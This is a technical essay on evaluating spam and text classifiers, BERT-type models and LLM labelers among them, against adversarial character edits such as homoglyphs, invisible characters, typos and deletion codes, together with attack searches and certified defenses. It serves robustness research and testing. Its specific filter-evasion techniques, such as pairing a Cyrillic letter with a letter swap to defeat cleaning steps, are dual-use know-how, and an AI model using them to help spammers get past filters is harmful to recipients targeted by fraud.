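Six of the techniques are visible to a reader: an inserted space, an inserted letter, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a similar-looking digit or symbol, and a replacement word. For these, the scripts could change only words on a list of the 500 most common spam keywords, and the character edits could change at most one character per keyword. The scripts left web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers intact. The other three techniques are invisible characters, homoglyphs and text-direction controls. The paper gives no limit on the number of these edits, so comparisons of visible and hidden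 techniques may partly reflect how many edits each script made.

"Spacing" here means inserting one space into a word. In *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022), an earlier study of the same problem, it means inserting spaces between the characters of a keyword.

#### The delivery check

An edit can't fool a filter on the recipient's phone if the phone network removes it, so Salman and colleagues sent ten messages for each hidden technique from a Samsung phone to another Samsung phone and to an iPhone, using both ordinary SMS and RCS, the newer internet-based standard. They report that invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones, but the sending app corrupted the text-direction controls.

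They judged this by looking at the messages on the screen, which is a weak check for these techniques. A message looks the same whether or not a zero-width space survived, and a Cyrillic а looks like the Latin letter that a cleaning step might have replaced it with. Listing the character codes of the received text would have shown which characters arrived. The app results are indirect evidence that at least some of the altered characters did. Mezo, an Android app, caught 89.6% of the original spam but 42.6% of the messages with invisible characters.

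The check also casts doubt on the apps' results for text-direction controls, which range from 31.7% to 36.7%. If the controls were corrupted before the text was sent, the apps must have received different text, perhaps with its letters visibly reversed. Salman and colleagues exclude this technique from their conclusions about real attacks.

#### Which model the edits were meant to fool

The paper describes an attack as a search for an edit that makes a filter fail, but it doesn't name the filter the search used. What a small drop shows depends on how the scripts chose their edits. If they searched against each filter separately, a small drop would be fairly strong evidence of robustness. If they placed edits without a search, the drop would describe only the average case. If they searched against one filter and reused the edits on the others, a small drop on those others would show that edits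 made for one model often fail on another.

The results rule out a separate search for harmful edits against at least some of the filters. One published model caught 78.3% of the original spam and 89.0% of the spam with inserted letters, and edits chosen to harm that model would hardly have raised its detection rate by 10.7 points. Separate searches are also implausible for the apps, because the researchers inspected each result by hand. The visible edits were therefore probably either naive or made for some other model.

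#### Which messages they edited

Salman and colleagues write that they edited 300 spam messages, chosen at random from the 5,000 in their test set. But one of their results is 99.74%, which is impossible with 300 messages. It equals 391 out of 392, and most of the results for the models are also consistent with a total of 392.

The messages don't look like a random sample either. A published filter based on RoBERTa caught 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages but 99.7% of the 300 selected for editing. For a random sample of that size, the figure would normally be between about 63% and 73%. A random forest, one of the simpler models that Salman and colleagues trained, caught 86.5% of the full set but only 61.7% of the selected messages. The large drops in their results are real for these messages, but may be larger or smaller for ordinary spam.

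### Harmless and harmful members of the same family

The table shows the percentage of spam that three of the published models and the app Mezo caught. "Tiny BERT" is the model that did better with inserted letters.

| Technique | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Tiny BERT | Mezo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 78.3 | 89.6 |
| Deleted letter | 95.4 | 94.1 | 80.6 | 59.4 |
| Inserted letter | 79.6 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 62.7 |
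| Swapped letters | 77.8 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Similar digit or symbol | 75.3 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 66.2 |
| Replaced word | 79.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 72.5 |
| Inserted space | 65.8 | 58.7 | 81.1 | 47.3 |
| Invisible characters | 91.3 | 17.6 | 55.6 | 42.6 |
| Homoglyphs | 31.9 | 17.6 | 70.9 | 41.2 |

Deleting letters caused a drop of 2.3 points, or about nine messages, on the DistilBERT filter, while swapping letters caused a drop of 19.9 points. Both techniques belong to the same family, and both scripts followed the same limits. A tester who had tried only deletions could therefore have wrongly reported that the filter tolerates typos. Deletion did at least 15 points less harm than swapping in six of the seven published models, but in all three phone apps it did the most harm of the four single-letter edits. So a mild effect on one kind of filter doesn't show that deletion will be mild on another.

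The gap is wider for character-code edits. The DistilBERT filter lost 6.4 points to invisible characters and 65.8 to homoglyphs, while the RoBERTa filter lost 82.1 points to each. Invisible characters probably hurt DistilBERT less because BERT-type tokenizers delete most of them and RoBERTa's doesn't. But if the tokenizer had deleted every inserted character, the DistilBERT score would have stayed at exactly 97.7%. Something else must have changed in these messages, perhaps because a program damaged the text when saving the file. Deletion alone can't explain the tiny BERT model's 22.7-point loss either.

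*SpamDam* (2024), another study of spam in text messages, gives a cleaner example. It tested a filter based on multilingual BERT with 250 spam messages, using code that searched for the most harmful places to insert characters. Invisible characters never changed a label, however many the code could insert. With no flips in 250 messages, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.2%, which is strong evidence that this technique rarely works against this filter. But deletion control codes, such as backspace, succeeded on 6.8% of the messages with a single edit, 14% with up to three and 20% with up to five.

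The invisible-character and deletion attacks both add codes that a reader never sees, but their results probably differ because of what remains after cleaning. Deleting an invisible character restores the original word. The deletion attack inserts an extra letter followed by a backspace code, which hides the letter on screen. If the tokenizer deletes the code and keeps the letter, the model receives a misspelled word.

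In the same experiment, the results also depended on the kind of text. The successful techniques worked on English and Spanish messages but never on Chinese or Indonesian ones, so a test using only Chinese messages would have found every technique in the study ineffective. With up to five edits, the deletion codes made the filter misclassify 15% of promotional messages and 3% of fake account alerts.

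A single technique can have both harmless and harmful versions. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), replacing vowels with look-alikes harmed detectors of machine-written text much more than replacing consonants did, even when the share of characters replaced was the same. When the attack replaced every "e" and "a", a RoBERTa-based detector caught only 0.26% of machine-written texts. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes several look-alikes for the digit 7. Popular chatbots could identify some of them, but most could not identify one that people read easily. A chatbot that can't identify a character won't necessarily answer a question wrongly because of it, but the example shows why a test of look-alikes needs more than one replacement per character.

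### Does training on one technique protect against its relatives?

Salman and colleagues also measured how far robustness to one technique carries over to another. They trained one version of a small BERT model on clean messages, a second on the same messages plus spam with inserted letters and invisible characters, and a third on a wider mix of visible and hidden edits. The edited training messages came from 10% of the spam. The table gives the percentage of spam each version caught. Some figures in the third column are calculated from the gaps the paper reports between the second and third versions.

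| Technique in the test | Clean training | Two techniques added | Wider mix added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (used in training) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible characters (used in training) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Inserted space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Similar digit or symbol | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
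| Homoglyphs | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |
| Text-direction controls | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

The second version came within 2.3 points of the third on the five visible techniques that were new to it, but was 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost completely within a family but not to techniques that work differently.

The results give some support to generalizing from one technique to others in its family. All six visible techniques did little harm to the clean-trained model, so a tester could have tried any one of them and roughly predicted the effect of the other five. After training on two techniques, the model missed at most 3.6% of the spam with visible edits, but about 20% of the spam with homoglyphs.

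But the five similar techniques had little room to improve, because the clean-trained model already caught 94.1% to 97.2% of that spam. Homoglyphs gained 38.4 points, far more than any other technique. Training on two techniques closed 66% of the gap between clean training and the wider mix for homoglyphs, but only 50% for inserted spaces. By this measure, more of the benefit carried over to the supposedly distant technique than to one of the supposedly close ones.

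Small differences in the table also mean little. On invisible characters, the model with the wider mix did 4.1 points worse than the one trained on two techniques, although more varied training should not have hurt. The paper reports only one training run per version, so a gap of 2.3 points could come from the run rather than the technique. The 19.8-point gap is much too large for that to be likely.

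The conclusion depends most on how one groups techniques into families. Salman and colleagues put replaced words in the same group as inserted letters and treat homoglyphs as different from both training techniques. But replacing a word with a related one is not a character edit, and it fits the pattern only because the model handled it well from the start. Invisible characters and homoglyphs both change character codes while leaving the text looking the same. If they count as one family, training on one member left a 19.8-point gap on another, and the experiment is evidence against generalizing.

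A tester should therefore decide which techniques belong together before seeing the results, and give a reason based on how they work. Otherwise the tester could easily group techniques because they gave similar results, and then present the similarity as a finding.

### When a claim about a family is possible

Testing more texts makes the result for one technique more certain, but it provides no evidence about the others. If someone drew a technique at random from a large family and found it harmless, the formula for zero flips would still allow up to 95% of the family to be harmful. If five random techniques were all harmless, the limit would be 45%. Real tests are even less informative, because testers pick familiar techniques that existing software supports, and developers may have prepared for the same ones. Similar techniques also provide less evidence than varied ones, and *On Evaluating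 Adversarial Robustness* warns that running many nearly identical attacks is not useful.

For some families, testing every character is better than sampling. A tester can insert each of the 24 invisible characters counted in *Fall of Giants* into a word and check whether the tokenizer produces the same tokens as for the clean word. If it does so for all 24, in every position where cleaning could work differently, then none of them can affect the model on any text, because the model's input is identical. This test requires no labeled messages. The result covers only the listed characters, and it doesn't hold if the app in front of the model handles them differently.

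The same reasoning works for a table of look-alike characters if a normalizer replaces each one with the ordinary letter. It doesn't work for typos, because the misspelled words reach the model and there are far too many to list. A claim about the typo family has to rest on tests of varied techniques and a search for harmful examples.

A tester who tries several techniques should record which texts withstand each one. The DistilBERT filter caught 65.8% of the spam with inserted spaces, its worst result among the visible techniques, and 77.8% of the spam with swapped letters. If some of the messages that escaped with swapped letters were different ones, the share caught under both techniques would be lower than 65.8%, possibly as low as 43.6% (65.8 + 77.8 − 100). The share of texts that withstand every tested technique is a better estimate of resistance to the family than the average over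 techniques, though it still overestimates that resistance because it leaves out untested techniques.

### Finding the reason for a near-zero result

A near-zero drop has at least seven possible explanations, and only the last reflects well on the classifier. The list below starts with the easiest checks. This order also avoids wasted work, such as collecting more texts when the tokenizer removes the edit.

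1. The edit never reached the model. Comparing the token sequences of the clean and edited texts settles this. If they are identical, the test measured the cleaning. The script may also have found nothing to edit, which a count of unchanged texts will reveal.

2. The rate was too low. The check is to raise it until people can no longer read the text. By then the classifier should be close to guessing. If it still seems unaffected, the test itself is probably faulty. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an image defense that supposedly held most attacks off even when they could change pixels by twice the entire valid range, and then reduces its accuracy to 0%. Another useful control is a deliberately weak filter, such as a list of forbidden words, which the same script ought to defeat. With a spam filter, the tester also has to edit legitimate messages, because a filter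 that flags all garbled text will catch edited spam at any strength.

3. The edits missed the decisive words. To find these, the tester deletes one word at a time from the clean text and records how far the score falls. Editing the words with the largest falls, and the same number of randomly chosen words for comparison, shows whether the choice of words made the difference. In *Evasion Attacks*, the digits altered "network" and "customer" in a message that began with "WINNER!!" and contained a claim code. The altered words may have mattered little to the filter.

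4. Other cues were sufficient. Here the tester deletes all the decisive words together. If the label changes, the filter needed them, and a stronger edit to those words might work. If it stays the same, the rest of the message was enough, and the near-zero result says little about how the model handles misspelled words. In the test by Salman and colleagues, every link and phone number stayed intact, so a filter that relied on them could have ignored the visible edits. Repeating the test with links and numbers removed from both versions, or with messages that have fewer cues, would show whether this happened.

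5. There were too few texts. The upper confidence bound on the flip rate gives the answer. If it is higher than the largest rate that would be acceptable, the tester needs more texts before drawing any conclusion.

6. The model had met the technique in training. The small BERT model caught 41.3% of the spam with homoglyphs after clean training and 99.5% after training on the wider mix of edits. The best check is this comparison between versions with and without edited training texts. If a developer has published only one version, the tester can change details that the model may have learned, such as the table of look-alikes or the share of letters replaced. A drop that appears only after such a change suggests that the model learned one script's habits.

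7. The classifier really tolerates the technique. This explanation remains if the edit reaches the model, the effect stays small as the rate rises through the readable range, editing the decisive words makes no difference, and the result holds on enough new texts and with varied implementations. It is still a claim about the edits that the tester tried.

Testing a second technique can help narrow down the causes. Deletions caused only a small drop in the DistilBERT filter's performance. Neither the limit of one character per keyword nor the intact links can fully explain this, because swapped letters did serious harm under the same limits and with the same links. Either the deletion script changed fewer words, which the paper doesn't report, or this filter tolerates a missing letter better than two letters in the wrong order. Counting the edited words would show which.

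### Spam filters that barely noticed

*SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman, Basta and two co-authors, 2025) provides a larger set of near-zero results on which to try these checks. It tests the same nine techniques on six language models that were simply asked to label messages as spam or legitimate. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the original spam and between 98.7% and 99.7% of the edited spam. The larger version of Llama 2 caught 96.9% of the original spam and at least 94.9% of the edited spam. The paper concludes that most such models are inherently robust.

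There is a simpler explanation for Llama 2. In a separate test on 5,000 legitimate messages, the larger version flagged 52.6% as spam. A model that flags more than half of harmless messages will also flag most edited spam, whether or not it can decipher the edits. The researchers edited no legitimate messages, so we can't tell from their results whether the model tolerates typos or just tends to answer "spam".

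That explanation doesn't work for GPT-4, which flagged only 0.2% of legitimate messages. But GPT-4 missed 14.3% of the spam in the full test set and only 1.3% of the messages chosen for editing, though the paper describes these as a random sample of the same set. The chosen messages must have been unusually easy for GPT-4. Misspelling a single keyword changes little in a message that contains several obvious signs of fraud, so the fourth explanation is still possible.

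DeepSeek's model shows that even a sound result may not hold for all models of a type. It caught 89.3% of the original spam and 94.9% of the spam with inserted letters, but only 81.6% of the spam with invisible characters. A tester who saw only its results for visible edits would have called it at least as robust as the other models.

### What naive tests are good for

Naive tests are still useful for accidental typos, where the average case matters. A search for the worst possible typo could make a serviceable filter look broken.

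Naive tests also indicate how well a classifier resists unskilled attackers, of whom there are many. *Fall of Giants* describes a 2018 phishing campaign that got past Microsoft Office 365's security by placing zero-width characters in the middle of web addresses. Inserting characters by a fixed rule like this requires no knowledge of the filter's scores. A naive test with the same characters could have exposed the weakness, and a filter that passed it would have withstood this part of the attack.

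A naive test can also bound the success rate of someone who tries repeatedly without learning from the results. If one random edit flips a given message with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is at most $kq$. Averaged over all messages, the success rate after $k$ tries is therefore at most $k$ times the average flip rate. If none of 1,000 messages flips in a test with one edit each, the average flip rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A spammer with ten random tries per message would then succeed on at most 3% of messages, and one with 50 tries on at most 15%.

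These limits apply only to edits from the tested script and to messages like those in the test, so they don't cover someone who watches which messages get through and adjusts the next attempt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* goes further and argues that resisting an attacker who doesn't know about a defense is a "bare-minimum" that in no way suggests resistance to later attacks. That standard is right for a paper that claims to have made a classifier secure, but too strict for an operator who wants to know how often typos will send customers' mail to the spam folder.

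Unskilled attackers can also quickly gain access to techniques that only skilled attackers could develop. Even if finding a harmful edit takes expertise and thousands of attempts, others may be able to use it afterwards by copying a script. An operator who relies on a naive test to rule out unskilled attacks therefore needs to repeat it whenever a new technique becomes public.

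## Searching for harmful edits when random ones do little

Suppose a test allows 100 different single edits to a message, and two of them flip its label from correct to incorrect. A random edit leaves the label correct 98% of the time. Fifty random draws have a 64% chance of finding at least one flip (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), or 75% if the script never repeats an edit. Trying all 100 edits finds both. On this message, average-case accuracy is 98%, while worst-case accuracy, which counts only the most harmful allowed edit, is zero.

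Real classifiers can have gaps almost as wide. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, replaced one word at a time in texts that a BERT classifier had labeled correctly. They tried every word in its vocabulary of about 30,000, in every position. For 90.9% of the pairs of a news text and a replacement word, no position produced an error, and for film reviews the figure was 83.8%. Yet an attack that used only the 50 most harmful words fooled the classifier on 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the reviews. The exhaustive check used training texts and the attack used test texts, but that can't explain such a large difference. (People judged that 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered reviews still deserved their original labels, so some of the successes don't count.)

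### Five kinds of test

Testers can search for harmful edits in several ways, which differ in how much access to the classifier and how many queries they need. A query is one run of the classifier on one text.

| Test | Access | Queries per text | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of $k$ random edits | Labels | $k$ | Worst-case accuracy is no higher than the result |
| Edits aimed at influential words | Usually scores | One per word, plus a few | The same, usually with a lower result |
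| Greedy or beam search | Usually scores | Hundreds or thousands | The same, usually with a still lower result |
| Exhaustive search | Labels | One per permitted edit | Worst-case accuracy equals the result |
| Certificate (a mathematical guarantee) | Control over how the classifier works | Thousands | Worst-case accuracy is at least the certified figure, at a stated confidence |

The first three give upper bounds on worst-case accuracy because every harmful edit they find is real, but they may miss others. Certificates give a lower bound because a text without one may still withstand every permitted edit. If the best attack leaves a classifier with 40% accuracy and certificates cover 25% of texts, worst-case accuracy is between 25% and 40%.

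Taking the worst of several random draws needs no new software, and it works well when harmful edits are common. If 2% of the permitted edits are harmful, about 150 draws will find one with 95% probability, but reaching the same probability takes about three million draws if only one edit in a million is harmful.

When random edits do little, a targeted search for harmful ones takes far fewer queries. Deleting each word in turn to find those that most affect the classifier's output takes 40 queries for a 40-word message. Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, combined this kind of search with look-alike characters to attack three misinformation classifiers.

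### One chosen typo, then two

Pruthi and colleagues tested four kinds of typo, none of which could change the first or last letter of a word, common function words, or words of fewer than four letters. These limits kept the reviews readable. When people checked 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier, they identified the original sentiment in 48.

One adversarially chosen edit reduced BERT's accuracy to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%, about half the accuracy expected from random guessing.

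The one-edit figure comes from trying every permitted edit, so it is the exact worst-case accuracy for that set. The two-edit search was greedy. It kept the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence, then tried each permitted edit to the remaining words. With 500 possible edits, this takes about 1,000 queries, while trying all pairs would take about 125,000. But the most harmful pair may not include the most harmful single edit, and the greedy search would then miss it. The true worst-case accuracy under two edits may therefore be below 24.6%.

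Further training on an extra set of reviews with one random typo each did not protect BERT, which scored 41.0% under one chosen edit and 15.8% under two, worse than before. Using a separate model to guess the intended words before BERT read them worked much better, with scores of 75.0% and 68.0%.

### Faster searches and hidden characters

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, built a greedy search called Charmer that can put any character in any position. It first puts a space in each position, including the gaps between characters, and records the effect. It then tries every character in the 20 positions where the space had the most effect, keeps the most harmful result and repeats the process.

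The film-review sentences used to test Charmer have about 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 60 characters, Charmer would need about 1,400 queries per edit, compared with about 13,000 for trying every character at every position. The positions Charmer chose also produced far more errors than the same number chosen at random.

The next table compares three searches on BERT classifiers. DeepWordBug, an older attack, puts random typos into influential words. In the second task, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question.

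| Search | Film reviews flipped | Average edits | Question task flipped | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 71.6% | 4.5 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.9% | 2.2 | 17.7% | 1.6 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 97.7% | 1.9 |

A tester who used only the search by Pruthi and colleagues on the question task would have found that 82% of the texts withstood it, yet Charmer flipped almost all of them. Default settings that allow few edits probably limited the older search, and a report would have to state them for readers to interpret the 82%.

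Each chosen edit also does far more harm than a random one. In tests by Chen and colleagues, random typos in 5% of characters lowered RoBERTa's average accuracy on film reviews by about 5 points. Charmer flipped the labels of 99.5% of the reviews that another copy of RoBERTa had labeled correctly, with 1.8 edits on average. However, a search that can use any letter will also find edits that change the meaning, such as "gun" for "fun", so relabeling a sample matters more for chosen edits than for random typos.

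At least some newer classifiers share this weakness. Brom's 2026 search changed 77.5% of the better Laya model's decisions with three typos.

Searches also work with edits that readers can't see. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) allowed up to five invisible characters, homoglyphs, text-direction edits or deletion codes per text. Their search starts with 32 random candidates and recombines the best ones for up to ten rounds, which takes roughly 350 queries. In one example, five zero-width spaces lowered a RoBERTa model's probability for the correct label from 99.8% to 0.3%. On 250 toxic comments, homoglyphs, text-direction edits and deletion codes reduced the performance of IBM's classifier by up to 75%.

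Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM classifier at any budget. Boucher and colleagues think its tokenizer probably ignores them.

The budgets are hard to compare across techniques because one unit allows one character for a homoglyph or invisible-character edit, two for a deletion and ten for a text-direction edit.

Hiding a classifier's scores may not help much either. When Boucher and colleagues aimed for each of the three labels in turn on the sentence-pair task, they got the chosen label up to 80.0% of the time with access to scores and up to 79.6% with labels alone. (One of the three was always the correct label, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any edit.)

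TextAttack's ready-made recipe uses the search by Boucher and colleagues. Salman and colleagues also used published code for their homoglyphs and invisible characters.

### Checking 431,842,320 versions of one sentence

Trying every combination of edits becomes impractical when each word can be edited. *Robust Encodings* permits one inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letter inside each word. "The" then has 78 versions: the original, one deletion, 25 replacements and 51 different insertions. "Was" also has 78, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390, so "the movie was miserable" has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 versions. Checking them all at 1,000 queries per second would take five days. The film reviews in the paper's test average about 10⁹⁷ versions each.

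The paper makes an exhaustive check possible by changing what the classifier reads. It sorts the 100,000 most common words into clusters that tend to group words that could turn into the same typo. A program then replaces each word, or any typo of it, with the most common word in its cluster. If every permitted misspelling of "miserable" leads to the same replacement, the classifier can't respond differently to them.

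For 66% of the film reviews, all permitted versions of the review become the same text. Most of the others produce only a few distinct texts, so the tester can run the classifier on each and find the exact worst-case accuracy, which was 80.7% for film reviews. A beam search, which keeps the five most harmful candidates at each step, reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy on the same task from 93.8% to 8.7%.

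The drawback is that the classifier can no longer distinguish some words. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.1% on clean film reviews, and from 86.2% to 76.1% on average across six tasks.

The exact figure for these classifiers also shows how much the beam search missed. Their average accuracy over the six tasks was 73.4% under the beam search and 71.3% under the exhaustive check. The gap could be much larger for ordinary BERT, which receives a different input for almost every misspelling.

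The exhaustive result covers only the permitted edits. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a classifier of this type under similar rules, they flipped its label on 0.96% of the film reviews it had labeled correctly. When they also allowed characters other than lowercase letters, such as spaces, they flipped 98.09%. When they relaxed only the rule against changing a word's last letter, they flipped 71.72%.

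### A guarantee from deleting words

A certificate can cover a set of edits without listing them. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced one such method, randomized deletion, for malware detectors. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text classifiers with any number of labels.

The method builds a new classifier from an existing one. It deletes each word of a text with probability $p$, uses the existing classifier to label what is left, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most common label.

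Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and an attacker replaces three words. With probability 0.9³, or 73%, the random deletion removes all three, leaving the same words as it would have without the attack. The replacements can affect only the other 27% of votes. At worst, the leading label loses 27 percentage points and the runner-up gains 27. If the lead was more than 54 points, no choice of three replacement words can change the result.

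The general formula for the number of word edits that the guarantee covers, called the certified radius, is

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

Here $\mu_1$ is a lower bound on the leading label's share of votes, $\mu_2$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and the brackets mean rounding down. The radius applies to any mix of inserted, deleted and replaced words. *RS-Del* explains that deleting words is enough to cover all three because the method only needs similar texts to produce similar collections of shortened texts.

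The table shows the results for RoBERTa, with the best of three deletion rates for each set of texts.

| Texts | Average length | Deletion rate | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with voting | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and legitimate email | 228 words | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Film reviews | 231 words | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| News, by topic | 38 words | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |

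The median email reached the maximum radius, since even a unanimous vote can give no more than six at a deletion rate of 90%. Deletion leaves only about 23 words of an average email, but these usually seem to be enough to recognize spam. Film reviews depend more on single words such as "not", which may explain their smaller radius and larger loss of accuracy.

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original filter. It also ensures only that a label stays the same, and the label may be wrong from the start. Each text took 1,000 runs to classify and another 4,000 to certify. The radius holds with 95% confidence because it is estimated from a random sample of votes.

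A newer version, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), deletes a larger share of longer texts. It increased the average radius by more than 50% over earlier methods, with clean accuracy at most 2% lower. For example, if it leaves 23 words of a 1,000-word email, it deletes 97.7% of the text, and a unanimous vote then covers up to 29 replaced words instead of six.

The paper also reports that the number of texts within the median radius grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED spam test, each additional word in the radius multiplied the number of texts by about a million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to an increase of only about five words in the radius.

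### What the radius counts

CERT-ED counts edits in whole words. One edit therefore covers any misspelling of a word, however many letters change, as well as any look-alike or invisible characters inside it. Splitting "funding" into "fun ding" counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion.

This measure is less useful against homoglyphs because an attacker can put one in nearly every word. An email with 228 altered words is far outside a radius of six, although it looks unchanged to the recipient. Mapping the look-alikes back to ordinary letters before the vote restores the original text, provided the mapping table includes every look-alike used.

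Long insertions are harder to handle. A spammer can add 50 harmless words below an advertisement, which puts it at an edit distance of 50 from the original, but it is still an advertisement. Adding "not" to a film review, by contrast, is a single edit but can reverse its meaning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

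### Edits that do harm only together

Suppose a spam filter looks for the word "funding" and cleans each message in two steps. First, it replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones, but only if the result is a word in its dictionary, so that it doesn't damage foreign names. Then it corrects the spelling of words written entirely in Latin letters.

| Edit | What the cleaning does | Result |
|---|---|---|
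| Swap two letters: "fundnig" | The spelling corrector restores the word | Caught |
| Cyrillic і for Latin i: "fundіng" | The look-alike step restores the word | Caught |
| Both: "fundnіg" | Neither step changes it | Missed |

In the last row, replacing the Cyrillic letter would give "fundnig", which isn't in the dictionary, so the first step leaves the word unchanged. The spelling corrector then skips the word because it contains a Cyrillic letter. Testing each technique separately would show no effect from either. More homoglyphs wouldn't help the attacker, because the first step restores them all as long as the word is otherwise spelled correctly.

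A greedy search could easily miss this pair too. Neither edit changes the score by itself, so the search has no basis for keeping one and looking for the other. A tester has to try the two techniques together or find the gap by reading the cleaning rules.

In simpler cases, drops in the score warn that combined edits might flip the label. If typos lower a message's spam score from 0.90 to 0.65 and homoglyphs alone do the same, neither flips the label at a threshold of 0.5, but two drops of that size would bring the score to 0.40. The effects may not add up exactly, but the separate results are reason enough to test the combination.

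Combined tests are necessary when a conclusion is about people who can combine edits, such as spammers, or about accidental errors that occur together, such as typos and missing punctuation.

Ten techniques form 45 pairs, so it makes sense to test a mixture of all ten first and split it up only if it does more harm than expected. The comparison should keep the total number of edits constant, because otherwise two techniques with one edit each may seem to reinforce each other when two edits of either kind would have done the same damage. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, two chosen insertions lowered BERT's accuracy to 26.4%, and two edits of any permitted kind lowered it to 24.6%, so mixing techniques added little.

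### When a search is not worth its cost

A search isn't always necessary. For accidental typos, the average case matters, and random edits can estimate it. If random edits already cut accuracy by 30 points, the classifier needs repair whatever the worst case is, and it is better to search the repaired version for weaknesses. If cleaning removes every permitted edit, the tokens are the same as those of the original text, so a search can't find a harmful edit.

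Search time can depend on the number of texts and settings. Boucher and colleagues needed about 18 seconds for each toxic comment, or about 25 hours for 250 comments with four techniques and five budgets. The exhaustive word replacements by Xu and colleagues took 197 hours on one graphics processor for the news texts and 115 hours for the film reviews.

A tester can save computation by starting with 100 texts and a simple search that needs few queries. If the search flips the classifier's label on 60 of them, the classifier is clearly vulnerable, so a more thorough search would add little. If it flips none, the tester should first try the search on a deliberately weak filter to check that the search works. It also helps to compare the search with random edits that use the same number of queries, since a search that flips fewer labels than random edits is probably faulty.

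A longer search is justified if attackers could run one themselves. Spammers can install a filtering app on their own phones and send it as many test messages as they like. They get less feedback from a company's internal mail filter, because they may never learn which messages arrived. But they may still be able to search on a similar public model and reuse the edits that work. Boucher and colleagues found that edits made to disrupt Google's translation service also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa.
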